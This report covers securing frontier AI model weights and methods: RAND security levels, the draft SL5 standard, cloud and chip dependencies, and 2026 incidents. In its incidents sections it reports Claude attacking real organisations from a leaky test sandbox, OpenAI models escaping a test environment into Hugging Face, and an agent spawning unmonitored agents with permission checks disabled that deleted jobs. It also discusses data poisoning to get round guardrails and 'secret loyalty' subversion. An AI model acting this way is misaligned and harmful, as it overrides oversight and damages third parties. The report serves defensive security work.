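# Coordinating high security across AI labs, cloud companies, data centres and governments without losing competitiveness

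## What has to be protected, from whom, and by whom?

Frontier AI security means protecting the most capable AI models, and the know-how and machines that produce them, from theft and tampering. A frontier developer, or AI lab, trains models at or near the highest current capability. Few labs own everything they need. Many rent computers from hyperscalers, the largest cloud computing companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google (Google is also a lab). Data centre operators own or run the buildings, the power and sometimes the machines that labs rent. Chip makers design the processors. A foreign intelligence service that wants a model can target any of these companies, and will presumably start with the one with the weakest security.

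### What an attacker would want

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. The developer first chooses the model's structure, called its architecture, then runs enormous amounts of data through it and adjusts the numbers until the outputs improve. The resulting files were terabytes in size for a leading model in 2024. The American non-profit research organisation RAND argued in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that these files deserve protection first, because they are the product of everything expensive that goes into a model, including data, research and computing. The computing cost a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

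A thief pays none of that, but to use stolen weights needs enough computers to run the model, at a cost RAND put below half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words). The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal. A stolen copy needs no further research, so it is usable almost immediately.

It also runs without the developer's safeguards. Labs train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and they monitor what customers ask for. The monitoring stays behind on the lab's own servers. Whoever holds the weights can strip out the safety training too, as Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, pointed out; Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group that works on the highest level of protection. And nobody can call a leaked copy back. By RAND's count in 2024, at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably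 two, had already leaked for good; the press reports it cited concerned Meta and the French company Mistral. (None of this applies to models whose developers publish the weights on purpose. Guarding one copy is pointless once anyone can download another.)

The second thing worth stealing is algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how behind a model, which are held in code, documents and people's heads. According to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), better methods halved the computing that a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a roughly threefold gain per year. A thief who steals a training method can use it to improve every model they build afterwards, whereas stolen weights give them only one model.

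That holds only if the thief can build models, though. Someone without chips, data and engineers can do little with a training recipe except sell it. So who ends up with the stolen material matters much more for insights than for weights, and the most worrying buyer is a state with a strong AI industry of its own.

An attacker may also prefer to tamper with a model rather than steal it. *AI Integrity*, by the think tank IAPS, defines integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise a model's behaviour. It distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model worse, from subversion, which makes a model work for the attacker. In 2025 a security researcher known as "Pliny the Liberator", acting alone, planted text in public code repositories from which the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 learned, and users could then get round the model's guardrails. This shows that an outsider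 can influence training through the data, though it falls well short of the case that worries IAPS most, a model with a "secret loyalty" that schemes for its hidden master across many situations without needing a trigger.

Integrity gets less attention than secrecy. RAND's 2024 report called it important but left it out of scope. One reason to take it more seriously, according to Thiergart, is that sabotage remains a threat even if a rival country has caught up and has nothing left to steal. Once AI systems do much of AI research, a few weeks lost to sabotage could decide who leads.

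### RAND's two scales

Most discussion of the subject borrows its vocabulary from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*. *Securing AI Model Weights* draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and the labs, and lists 38 "attack vectors", or ways to steal weights, in nine categories. Many are mundane, such as exploiting software that nobody updated, using a stolen password, or finding a forgotten second copy on a less secure machine. Others are espionage techniques, such as bribery, extortion, planting job candidates on behalf of a foreign service, tampering with supplies, and eavesdropping on the signals that electronic equipment gives off. The most extreme are armed break-ins and military takeover. RAND found evidence that the vast majority have been used in the real world. The attack vectors are also largely independent, so a lab with flawless software can still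 lose its weights through a bribed employee.

Which attack routes matter depends on who is attacking, so RAND sorted attackers into five classes of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) by skill, staff, time and money. Each class can do everything the classes below it can. Experts then estimated how feasible each attack was for each class, on a scale from one to five. RAND used these estimates to define five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each describing the protection a system needs against the attacker class with the same number. RAND introduces each defensive measure at the lowest level where attackers could plausibly carry out the attack it prevents.

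| Attacker class | Typical attackers | Staff and time | Budget for the operation | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1: likely stops amateur attempts |
| OC2 | Professional hackers working opportunistically | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2: likely stops most moderate-effort or untargeted professional attacks |
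| OC3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, well-funded terrorists; insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with far fewer resources but real access | Up to $1 million | SL3: likely stops syndicates and insiders |
| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, a year, with state resources | Up to $10 million | SL4: likely stops most of these agencies' standard operations |
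| OC5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | SL5: could plausibly claim to stop most such operations |

The largest jump in attacker capability is from OC4 to OC5. An OC5 operation has ten times the people and a hundred times the money of an OC4 operation, plus access that a state has built up over decades. OC5 operations are also rare. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. The definition of SL5 is correspondingly weaker. SL1 to SL4 describe systems that will "likely" hold, while SL5 describes a system for which someone could plausibly claim this. In 2024 RAND wrote that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community.

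RAND put disgruntled employees and gangs of ten professional hackers in the same third class, OC3, because defending against either takes a comparable investment. An insider threat is harm done by someone with legitimate access, whether willing, bribed or coerced. The classes above OC3 also involve insider threats, because intelligence services recruit insiders too.

For each level, RAND lists concrete measures, called benchmarks, which it says are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". There is no SL3 certificate, so a company that says it has reached SL3 is relying on its own interpretation of RAND's guidance. The experts agreed closely about what SL1 and SL2 involve, but much less about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation, so the upper levels are best read as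 informed estimates. They also assume a foreign attacker working in secret, so a company whose own government wants the weights has a harder problem than the scale describes.

Much of the protection at the upper levels comes from isolation. An air gap means that a protected system has no network connection to the outside world. A weight enclave, a term from the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), is an isolated zone inside a protected network, and the most sensitive weights never leave it for use elsewhere. Confidential computing uses hardware features to protect data and code even from the owner of the machine that runs them. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, treats it as an answer for organisations that move sensitive work onto other people's computers, as a lab does when it rents a data centre.

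### Why methods are harder to contain than weights

The 2026 RAND report applies the same attacker classes to algorithmic insights and defines five corresponding "insight security levels". It draws on consultations with 20 experts and lists 44 attack vectors. Most carry over from the weights report, but six are new: a conversation in which someone coaxes out a secret, an employee who has left, a stranger reading a researcher's screen over their shoulder, surveillance from inside or outside the building, and training data that an attacker has altered so that the model reveals secrets.

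Weights are easier to protect than insights for two reasons. First, weights are huge, so copying them out takes time and produces traffic that someone can notice or throttle, while an important insight may fit into a few lines of code or a couple of sentences. Participants in the RAND workshop gave the example of the transformer, the design underlying today's language models, and said an idea of that size could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. Second, people can use weights without having a copy. A lab can keep every copy on its servers and let researchers work through software that doesn't give them the file. But researchers can't use an idea without knowing it, and many techniques are useful only once a lot of engineers know them.

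Some insights are more exposed than others. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues distinguish them by their size and complexity, how many people need them, where they are kept, and whether outsiders can infer them from the finished product. A training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines of code is hard to steal by memorising it. As soon as the first "reasoning" model went on sale, every competitor knew that there were models that work through a problem at length before answering. Some insights also lose their value within weeks because another lab discovers them independently, so guarding them for years makes little sense.

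The experts ranked human intelligence, meaning spies and careless talk, as the highest-priority threat. They also rated several routes as feasible even for an OC1 amateur, such as misconfigured systems and former employees, because these depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. The report's main remedy is compartmentalisation, dividing knowledge so that no single person, document or machine holds all of it. A lab could reasonably aim for different levels, for example SL4 for weights and only SL2 for insights. The reverse would make little sense, since stolen weights also reveal some of the methods behind them.

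### One model, many hands

It helps to follow a single model from the chip to the customer and ask who could touch the weights along the way.

The chip maker never holds them, but it decides what the hardware can protect, for instance whether a server's administrator can read the memory of the AI processors inside it. A lab that wants better protection has few other suppliers to choose from. The Foundation for American Innovation notes in *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) that so few companies make the key hardware that buyers have little leverage over them.

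Training takes place in a data centre, on as many as tens of thousands of processors working together. *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft by Guo and Tomlinson (2026), describes how the weights are held during training in fast memory packaged with each processor. Hardware at this scale fails daily, sometimes hourly, so the system frequently saves checkpoints, which are snapshots from which training can resume. Each checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model, as the Foundation for American Innovation points out, so there are many copies to guard before the model is finished.

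At this stage, the lab's engineers can reach the weights, and whoever administers the cluster potentially can too. On rented machines, that may be the hyperscaler's staff. Technicians who repair or replace equipment get physically close to the weights. A data centre operator that supplies only the building and the power may have no login, but it controls the doors and chooses the guards.

After training, the lab's researchers test the model, adjust it and use it inside the company. One of the sharpest disagreements among RAND's experts was over how many researchers need direct access to the weights. Some insisted that a lab must cut the number to the low tens or give up on security, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

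Customers who use the lab's own service send in text and get text back. They never see the weights, although RAND's list includes attacks that try to copy a model by questioning it. Other customers buy access through a hyperscaler, which runs the machines in place of the lab. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock*, a guide for users of Amazon's AI service, explains that Amazon Web Services (AWS) manages the machines and that Anthropic's staff have no access to them. AWS's *Data protection* page describes the same arrangement, in which AWS keeps one account per model provider in each region. Amazon's team owns and operates the account, and the provider cannot enter it.

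This suits customers who want their data kept from the lab, and it shuts out a rogue Anthropic employee. But it also means that the safety of Anthropic's most valuable asset depends on premises Anthropic can't enter. The guide lists 27 regions, including Cape Town, Tel Aviv, São Paulo and the United Arab Emirates. Amazon can route requests from one region to another, so there may not be a copy of the model in each, but the list gives some idea of how far away a model may be stored. Anthropic and Amazon can also be stricter. The guide offers Claude Mythos Preview, a model for invited customers only, in a single region in Virginia. RAND also considered a case in which a customer runs the model on its own premises, so that neither the lab nor the cloud company holds those weights.

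Governments don't need to handle the weights at any point on this route unless they are customers. Their role is to find out what hostile intelligence services are planning, vet people in ways private employers can't, and write standards. Work on standards for AI security has barely begun. The Foundation for American Innovation surveyed the most widely used security standards and concluded that none was designed with AI training in mind. Guo and Tomlinson's July 2026 draft is groundwork for guidelines that NIST has yet to write. It covers only the computing environment and leaves buildings, power, staff and suppliers to other work.

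Because so many parties hold copies or keys, the model is about as safe as the most careless of them makes it. Economists call this a weakest-link problem. There is also an externality, a harm or benefit that a company leaves out of its decisions because it falls on others. If a stolen model helps someone attack a hospital, the lab and its cloud provider bear only part of the damage.

Thiergart thinks SL5, unlike the levels below it, requires industry and government to build the solution together. The Task Force wants labs to have the option of switching to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to, which means preparing now what takes years to build. It does not ask them to operate at SL5 today. According to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, by the Institute for Security and Technology, the difficulty is reaching SL5 while maintaining productivity and national competitiveness, which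 demands unprecedented coordination among AI companies, hyperscalers, data centre providers and the governments of several countries.

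## How secure are the leading AI companies now?

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times*, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Reuters said in a story carried by *Daily Sabah* that it could not verify the report and that neither company had immediately responded to its request for comment.

If the rating is right, the two companies can probably keep out criminals but can't count on keeping out a foreign intelligence service. A top cyber power can run 100 or more OC4 operations a year, each with far more people and money than SL3 is built to withstand. So China would have a reasonable chance of getting into either company without making it one of its few top priorities.

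### How far to trust the ratings

RAND does not certify companies, so someone had to judge how closely each company's defences match RAND's benchmarks. Reuters does not say who did this or when. Some newspapers have also worded the finding less precisely. Reuters wrote "at or just below" Level 3, but India's Free Press Journal (2026) wrote "at or below Level 3", which could mean SL1.

The experts who spoke on the record were as critical. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security practices, told the *Financial Times* that the companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, said the labs could do a lot more and that someone should require them to. Rosen's judgement is more useful because it is more specific,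 but she may know the same assessments as the two anonymous sources, in which case it is not independent evidence.

The companies didn't dispute the rating in their replies, as reported in *No one is safe* (2026) by the Greek outlet ProtoThema. Anthropic said that countering advanced state-backed attackers needs more investment, and that protecting the most powerful models is a national security matter on which industry and government have to work together. OpenAI called protecting its models a top priority and said it defends them in several layers, some of which use AI, a description that fits almost any level on RAND's scale.

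Both companies are hiring from US intelligence to defend themselves against state espionage, as Constantin reported in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (2026).

The reported ratings cover only these two companies. Security at Google, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceXAI may be better or worse, and the absence of a leaked rating is not evidence that it is good.

### What Anthropic concedes

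Anthropic had already reached much the same verdict on itself. In August 2026 it published its *Risk Report* (2026), a 186-page assessment of the dangers its models pose, with an appendix on the security of model weights. According to a summary on the cybersecurity blog ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the appendix describes protections aimed at cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. It explicitly excludes both sophisticated insiders and state attackers who chain together software flaws nobody else has discovered. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer is currently secure against these attackers.

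Anthropic knows its own defences and has no obvious reason to make them sound worse than they are, so what it says about them is credible. It is much less able to judge its competitors, since it can't inspect their networks, and a company that admits to a weakness has a reason to say that others share it. Still, anyone who argues that another lab is safe against states would need evidence.

Anthropic calls its current protections ASL-3, for "AI Safety Level 3", a level on its own scale that is easily confused with RAND's SL3. The two standards treat insiders differently. RAND's third class of attackers includes insiders, so a company at SL3 should probably stop them. Anthropic's standard used to exclude only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees whom a foreign service controls. In May 2025, according to the change log that Anthropic (2026) keeps for its Responsible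 Scaling Policy (its rules for handling dangerous capabilities), the company amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state was behind them. Anthropic called this a minor revision, but it removed a good part of what separates SL3 from SL2. A company could therefore meet ASL-3 in full and still be "just below SL3", which is where the *Financial Times* put it.

The appendix lists ten controls that Anthropic has in place. Some make it hard to take the weights out. Anthropic limits how much data can leave its network, divides the network into separate segments and restricts where cloud storage can be. Others make it hard to reach the weights at all. Two people must approve any access, only approved programs and devices will work, staff log in with physical security keys, and those with powerful cloud accounts must prove who they are every hour. Anthropic also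 monitors its systems centrally for unusual behaviour. The two-person rule is a real obstacle to a lone bribed employee but a smaller one to an intelligence service that can recruit two people, or recruit one and steal the other's credentials. It is hard to say more about how well the controls work, because Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without indicating which six.

Anthropic also expects the job to get harder, for three reasons that ai.rud.is finds plausible:

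- It keeps adding computers at cloud providers whose security is at different stages of maturity, which gives attackers more places to try.
- AI models are improving faster than defences are, and attackers can use them too.
- As labs close the easier ways to obtain a model's abilities, for instance by copying it through its outputs, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive.

### The hardening effort of 2026

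Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August, describes a company-wide security effort that began in early April, when the security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Claude Mythos, Anthropic's new class of model, was capable enough to interest well-resourced attackers. Employees were also running so many autonomous AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) that the usual ways of controlling access were no longer suitable.

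Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. As part of this work, the company cut the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block all unapproved outgoing traffic.

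Blocking outgoing traffic by default is one of the more obvious ways to protect a file that is terabytes in size. It is good news that Anthropic does this, but if it started in spring 2026, at least some of its clusters had been running without it before then, which is a little alarming.

The effort has not changed the company's formal position either. The August report covers events up to mid-July, by which time most teams had finished, and it still leaves capable states out of scope. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz praises the company for disclosing so much but thinks this level of protection is no longer good enough, given what Anthropic now has to protect. The August report mentions an internal "Model 2", somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, which Anthropic said it had no plans to release, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model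 2"* (2026). Outsiders can't buy access to a model like that or train their own model on its answers, so an adversary who wants it has to steal it.

### What the known incidents show

In October 2026 eSecurity Planet reported that AI agents belonging to Cathedral, a security start-up, had broken into Anthropic's business systems. The agents got in through third-party software in under 12 hours and, by Cathedral's account, reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations with Claude. It said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of Anthropic's bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

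The intrusion is not evidence that the intruders could have reached the weights, since a company can guard its models far better than its payroll. But salary records and private messages would be very useful to an intelligence service looking for someone to bribe or blackmail.

The other October incident involved an insider. On 9 October, the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. According to TechSpot, OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. That is only partly reassuring, because a microphone could not steal weights but could pick up plans and methods, the algorithmic insights that RAND found harder to contain. Even if the accusation is true, it does not show that a foreign state was involved.

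Anthropic itself reported a third case, from April 2026. Contractors at companies that label its training data exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain a key that let them use several models. They had access to one of these, the invitation-only Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out, and says that nobody accessed customer data or the weights, which they would have needed to copy a model. The contractors got in through a supplier, as one would expect from a weakest-link problem.

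In the year's most publicised security failures, the AI models themselves did the breaking in. In July Anthropic disclosed that Claude had attacked real organisations during tests of its hacking skills. The tests were supposed to run without internet access, but an outside partner had left a connection open. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson report in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* that Claude took credentials and a database from one organisation and used malicious software to steal credentials from another. OpenAI's models had escaped from a separate test environment and got into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said many in the field would call Anthropic's lapse "sloppy".

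Anthropic replies that its internal security played no part in this, which is fair because nobody broke into Anthropic and no weights went missing. The incidents are better evidence of how long a lab can take to notice a problem. The earliest of the break-ins by Claude happened in April. Anthropic found them in late July, after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review 141,006 test runs.

### Why silence proves little

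On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, a member of the US House of Representatives, wrote to AI companies asking for data on attempted theft. This data would be useful because the number of thefts reported in newspapers is a poor guide to the number that happen.

A company may not notice that its model has been stolen, because copying a model leaves the original in place and working as before. The company finds out only if its monitoring detects the thief entering or leaving its systems, or if the thief later reveals the theft. A spy service has every reason to keep the theft secret, since the victim would otherwise fix the vulnerability and look for any insider who helped.

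The monitoring also has gaps. Anthropic's report describes an employee who gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started further agents, with their permission checks switched off and nothing monitoring them, and one of these deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic noticed because of the deletions, which a careful thief would have avoided. In another case, a setting that switched off safety filters for outside contractors also switched off the logging that would have revealed the problem, and this went on for eleven months. Neither incident was a theft, and Anthropic deserves credit for making them public. But a company that can overlook its own mistakes for that long could also overlook an attacker who is trying to hide.

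The absence of a reported theft is weak evidence that none has happened. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone believes there is a 20% chance that a foreign service has already copied a certain company's weights, and that such a theft would have had a 30% chance of becoming public by now. Hearing nothing should lower the estimate to about 15%. Silence would be reassuring only if thefts were much more likely to be detected, and the OC4 and OC5 operations that matter most here are the hardest to detect.

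The lack of reported thefts is some evidence that no leading model has been stolen. Terabytes leaving a network that restricts outgoing traffic should set off an alarm, and a Chinese company that suddenly sold an exact copy of Claude would attract attention. But a government could run a copy in a closed facility, for hacking or weapons research, without attracting notice. An intelligence service may also have access to a company's network already but not have used it to steal a model. New models overtake old ones within months, so it may prefer to wait for one that is worth the risk of losing its access.

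### How long the gap may last

The SL5 Task Force wants labs to be able to operate at SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Whether that is soon enough depends on when stolen weights become much more dangerous than they are today. That will probably be when AI can do most of AI research, because whoever stole such a model could use it to do that research.

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at which AI doubles the pace of AI progress. By the time its models reach that threshold, the company plans to have completed "moonshot" security projects aimed at unprecedented protection against the world's best-resourced attackers. According to the policy's change log, it had launched these projects by April 2026. It also plans to keep central logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for signs of intruders and disloyal insiders.

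According to the August report, Anthropic's models have not reached the threshold. Anthropic is less confident of this than before, because its models now score too high on its most concrete tests for those tests to measure further progress. One test that can still measure progress is CoBench, in which a model has to find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. thezvi reports that Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%.

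Three scores, one of them lower than the one before, are too few to extrapolate from. But closing the remaining gap on that test looks more likely to take a few model generations than a decade, and Anthropic's early-warning threshold, a doubling of the pace, could be reached before full replacement. So it is quite possible that in 2027 a lab will have a model that dramatically speeds up AI research while its defences are still built to stop criminals.

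## What would the highest security level require, and who would build each part?

The fullest public answer is probably the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which Thiergart and colleagues published as version 0.1 in March 2026. Security staff from AI labs, data centre companies and government helped shape it. The web edition, updated on 4 June, is still version 0.1 and contains 43 controls.

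The draft assumes an attacker with about 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion (OC5). It is mainly intended for a lab close to automating AI research, which would earn more from using its best model for in-house research than from selling access to it. The design therefore focuses on protecting a model used inside the company and barely covers customer use.

Under the draft, each lab decides which of its models are dangerous enough to need SL5. SL5 protects the weights of these "covered models", along with research and software that would help a rival build something similar, the data that goes into the models (which an attacker could poison) and the text they produce (which an attacker could use to train a copy). Thiergart and colleagues count a misaligned AI that tries to smuggle itself out as another kind of insider, but they leave defences specific to it for a later version.

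The draft is an overlay, meaning an addition to an existing set of controls, in this case NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls. Many of the catalogue's entries leave details blank. One, for example, calls for double-door entrances at locations the organisation chooses, and the SL5 draft specifies every entrance and exit of the protected area. An organisation that already follows the catalogue can therefore see what it would have to change. The Foundation for American Innovation had recommended the same approach a month earlier, and NIST is writing its own AI overlays.

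Version 0.1 includes only measures that take years to prepare. A lab that met all 43 of its controls would still not reach SL5, because it would also need most of the controls in existing high-security standards. Later versions will map those controls.

### The network

The SL5 network is air-gapped, but it can connect several sites, including an office in San Francisco, over encrypted links. Each link uses at least two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic.

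The weight enclaves are inside this network. Training a covered model, running it, adjusting it and studying its internals all happen there. No program runs in an enclave until it has been tested and cryptographically signed, so researchers can't open a session and try things out. Each enclave stays within one building and has no direct network connection to another enclave.

To run an experiment, a covered model would write the code inside the enclave and send it out through hardware that caps outgoing data so tightly that copying out the weights would take impractically long. The experiment would then run in a confined environment elsewhere on the SL5 network. Code that nobody has fully reviewed could run there because it couldn't reach the covered weights. The cap's great advantage is that it would still work if every alarm failed, but it wouldn't stop a research insight that fits into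 a few lines from leaking.

A network with no outside connections can't serve customers either. In a 2025 talk, Thiergart called it an open question whether labs could keep answering users' requests at SL5. A lab could presumably still use its ordinary systems to sell models it hadn't designated as covered.

### The buildings

The draft borrows from ICD 705, the directive US intelligence agencies follow when building rooms for their most sensitive secrets. It requires every machine on the SL5 network, and every place from which someone can use that network, to be in a "Red Zone" with unbroken walls, floor and ceiling. Red Zones have soundproofing, no windows (unless safety codes require them), and entrances with two interlocking doors that stop one person from following another in. Phones, cameras, microphones and all wireless equipment must stay outside.

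Someone nearby could learn secrets from stray signals or from power consumption, which varies with what the equipment is doing. Red Zones therefore need metal shielding and their own power conditioning. Racks that hold covered models get a second shield, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. The second shield is also there because Thiergart and colleagues think an advanced model might be able to vary its hardware's emissions to communicate in secret.

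How much of ICD 705 applies depends on which threats a lab wants to prevent. Preventing the theft of weights and encryption keys requires only some of it, while preventing sabotage and the theft of methods requires more. Luis Cosio, a co-author of the draft, presented AI705, a separate overlay for buildings, at a July workshop on data centre security organised by NIST (2026).

The draft is much less strict than its model about certification, because it lets the company's own chief security officer, or the site's security manager, certify that a building complies. The drafters themselves ask whether this gives meaningful assurance. Self-certification seems unlikely to be as good as a government inspection, since I-beams and shielding are expensive to redo and the person signing the certificate works for the company that has just paid for them.

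### The chips

In an AI server, an ordinary processor, the host, hands out work to the accelerators, the specialised chips that do the calculations. Whoever controls the host can normally get at what the accelerators hold. The draft wants accelerators that protect themselves even when an attacker owns the host:

1. The accelerator proves its identity with a key that the manufacturer built into it, and proves which firmware (its built-in software) it started with. This is called attestation.
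2. The owner of the weights checks the proof before sending anything, and sends the weights encrypted.
3. The accelerator blocks the host from the relevant memory, and only then decrypts the weights.
4. Accelerators that work together encrypt everything they send one another.
5. Before the host gets its access back, the accelerator encrypts whatever it hands over.

The accelerator also refuses unsigned code and resists physical tampering, because the weights have to be unencrypted somewhere while it calculates with them.

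This is a strict form of confidential computing, and chips on the market in March 2026 fell short of it. According to Thiergart and colleagues, memory isolation in Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators relies on a secure mode of the host's processor, so the accelerator doesn't control its own isolation. Vendors also don't claim that their commercial products withstand physical attacks.

A compromised host might leak the weights by combining operations that are each permitted and harmless on their own into a harmful sequence. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, has the firmware check the sequence and doesn't rely on the host's processor. A lab could also merge many small operations into a few large ones and verify that these don't leak the weights. This wouldn't require the chip maker's help, but it would make the software more complicated.

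The chip maker has to design everything else into the chip before sending it for manufacture. If a feature takes three years to develop, a lab that asked for it in March 2026 would get it in 2029, the end of the draft's target period. The draft lists as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

### The staff

The draft sorts every job into one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate work (level 1) to direct custody of the weights (level 5). Everyone fills in a private version of the US government's long questionnaire for security clearance applicants. At levels 4 and 5, the company also interviews the person and their references. It repeats its checks every 18 months at level 1 and every 13 months at level 5. Obligations grow with access. People at level 3 report foreign contacts, those at level 4 also give notice of travel, and those at level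 5 accept restrictions on what they do after leaving.

Two people must approve sensitive operations on weights, and at least one must be a level 5 custodian. Only level 5 staff may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times.

Read literally, these rules conflict with the rest of the design. Anyone who uses the SL5 network must be in a Red Zone, so every researcher who uses it needs either level 5 status or a level 5 colleague escorting them all day. A lab would have to either give hundreds of people a level intended for custodians of the weights, which would defeat its purpose, or employ a great many escorts. Presumably a later version will relax the rule for offices.

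### Suppliers and incoming data

For hardware, the draft mostly follows existing NIST guidance. Companies keep an inventory of suppliers, assess them continuously, and buy critical parts from more than one where they can. They test components for counterfeits and inspect them for tampering, by X-ray and other methods. Contracts have to pass security requirements down the supply chain, even to a supplier's supplier's supplier. Chip makers have to guard against tampering during design and manufacture, since someone who alters a chip in the factory can bypass every protection it offers.

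A lab can cut its network off from the internet, but its models still need outside data, and an attacker may have planted something in it. The draft treats poisoned training data, and text that tricks a model into misbehaving, as a kind of malicious software. All incoming data waits in an isolated staging area while automated systems examine it, and people review all or a sample of what those systems flag. The lab records which version of the detector checked which data, so that it can recheck the data with a better version later.

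### Who has to act, and how early

The draft mostly addresses "organisations" without saying which ones. The table below assigns each part to the companies that control what has to change. The draft gives no timeline in months for any stream, only a general warning that buildings, hardware and new organisational skills take years.

| Stream | What has to exist | Who has to act | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
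| Network | Air-gapped network, weight enclaves, a cap on outgoing data, encrypted links | The lab designs it; the hyperscaler builds and runs it on rented machines; government could give access to better encryption devices | Tied to the buildings and encryption hardware, so years for a new site |
| Buildings | Red Zones, shielding, double doors, alarms | The data centre operator, or whoever else builds the site; the lab for its own offices | Years; has to be in the plans before construction |
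| Chips | Accelerators that shut out the host, prove their identity and resist tampering | The chip maker, at the request of labs and hyperscalers | Years; has to be in the design before manufacture |
| Staff | Five levels of vetting and monitoring, two-person rules | The lab, for its own people; the hyperscaler and data centre operator for theirs; government for checks that companies can't make | Years to build up; longer if it takes new law |
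| Suppliers | Inspections, second sources, security terms in every contract | Every company that buys equipment, and its suppliers | Starts before purchasing |
| Incoming data | Staging area and reliable detection of poisoned data | The lab, with outside researchers | Unknown; detection needs a research breakthrough |

No company can meet all these requirements alone. A lab can write rules for its enclave, but it can't add memory isolation to an accelerator that another company designed, or shielding to a finished building. The chip maker can supply the isolation, but it doesn't control how many people the lab allows to access the weights.

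Google is a good test of whether one company could reach the highest security level alone, because it is a lab and a hyperscaler and designs its own accelerators. It could decide internally what Anthropic has to negotiate with several companies. But even Google relies on other firms to manufacture its chips, and it can't check job applicants against intelligence agency files. So it would need the government's help too, though mainly with vetting and supplies.

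The companies in question are at least talking. The Institute for Security and Technology says the Task Force's executive track includes lab executives, data centre operators, chip providers and government representatives. The draft's acknowledgements include the security chief of OpenAI and the deputy security chief of Anthropic. However, nobody listed there gives a current job at Amazon, Microsoft, Google or Nvidia, which would have to do much of the building, although several people used to work at Google. The list was unfinished and includes only those who wanted to appear, so their absence proves little.

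According to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, the SL5 team is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier labs. Building them should help settle which of the draft's rules are workable.

### A rented cluster in somebody else's building

If a lab rents machines from a hyperscaler, which leases the building from a data centre operator, five groups of people could gain access to the lab's model weights or help someone else do so.

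| Who | Their route to the weights | What confidential computing would change |
|---|---|---|
| The lab's engineers | They work with the weights | Nothing, for those whose jobs require access |
| The hyperscaler's administrators | They control the host machines and the network that manages them | Would shut them out of the accelerators' memory, provided that the lab checks the chips' proofs and holds the keys |
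| Technicians | They open servers and replace parts | Little at present; more once chips resist tampering |
| The building's guards and engineers | They can let someone in, or near the cables | Encryption protects what travels along the cables, but not against stray signals |
| The chip maker | It signs the firmware that enforces the other protections | Everyone depends on the chip maker even more |

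Administrators' access is a bigger risk than it appears, because each server contains a small separate computer through which staff can control it remotely. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that a break-in to this management system can spread across a whole cluster. Confidential computing helps most with this risk, because it would make a hyperscaler's thousands of employees, and anyone who steals their passwords, much less of a threat to the weights.

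It does less for the other four groups, and it doesn't ensure that the machines keep running, because the hyperscaler can still switch them off and the building's owner can cut the power.

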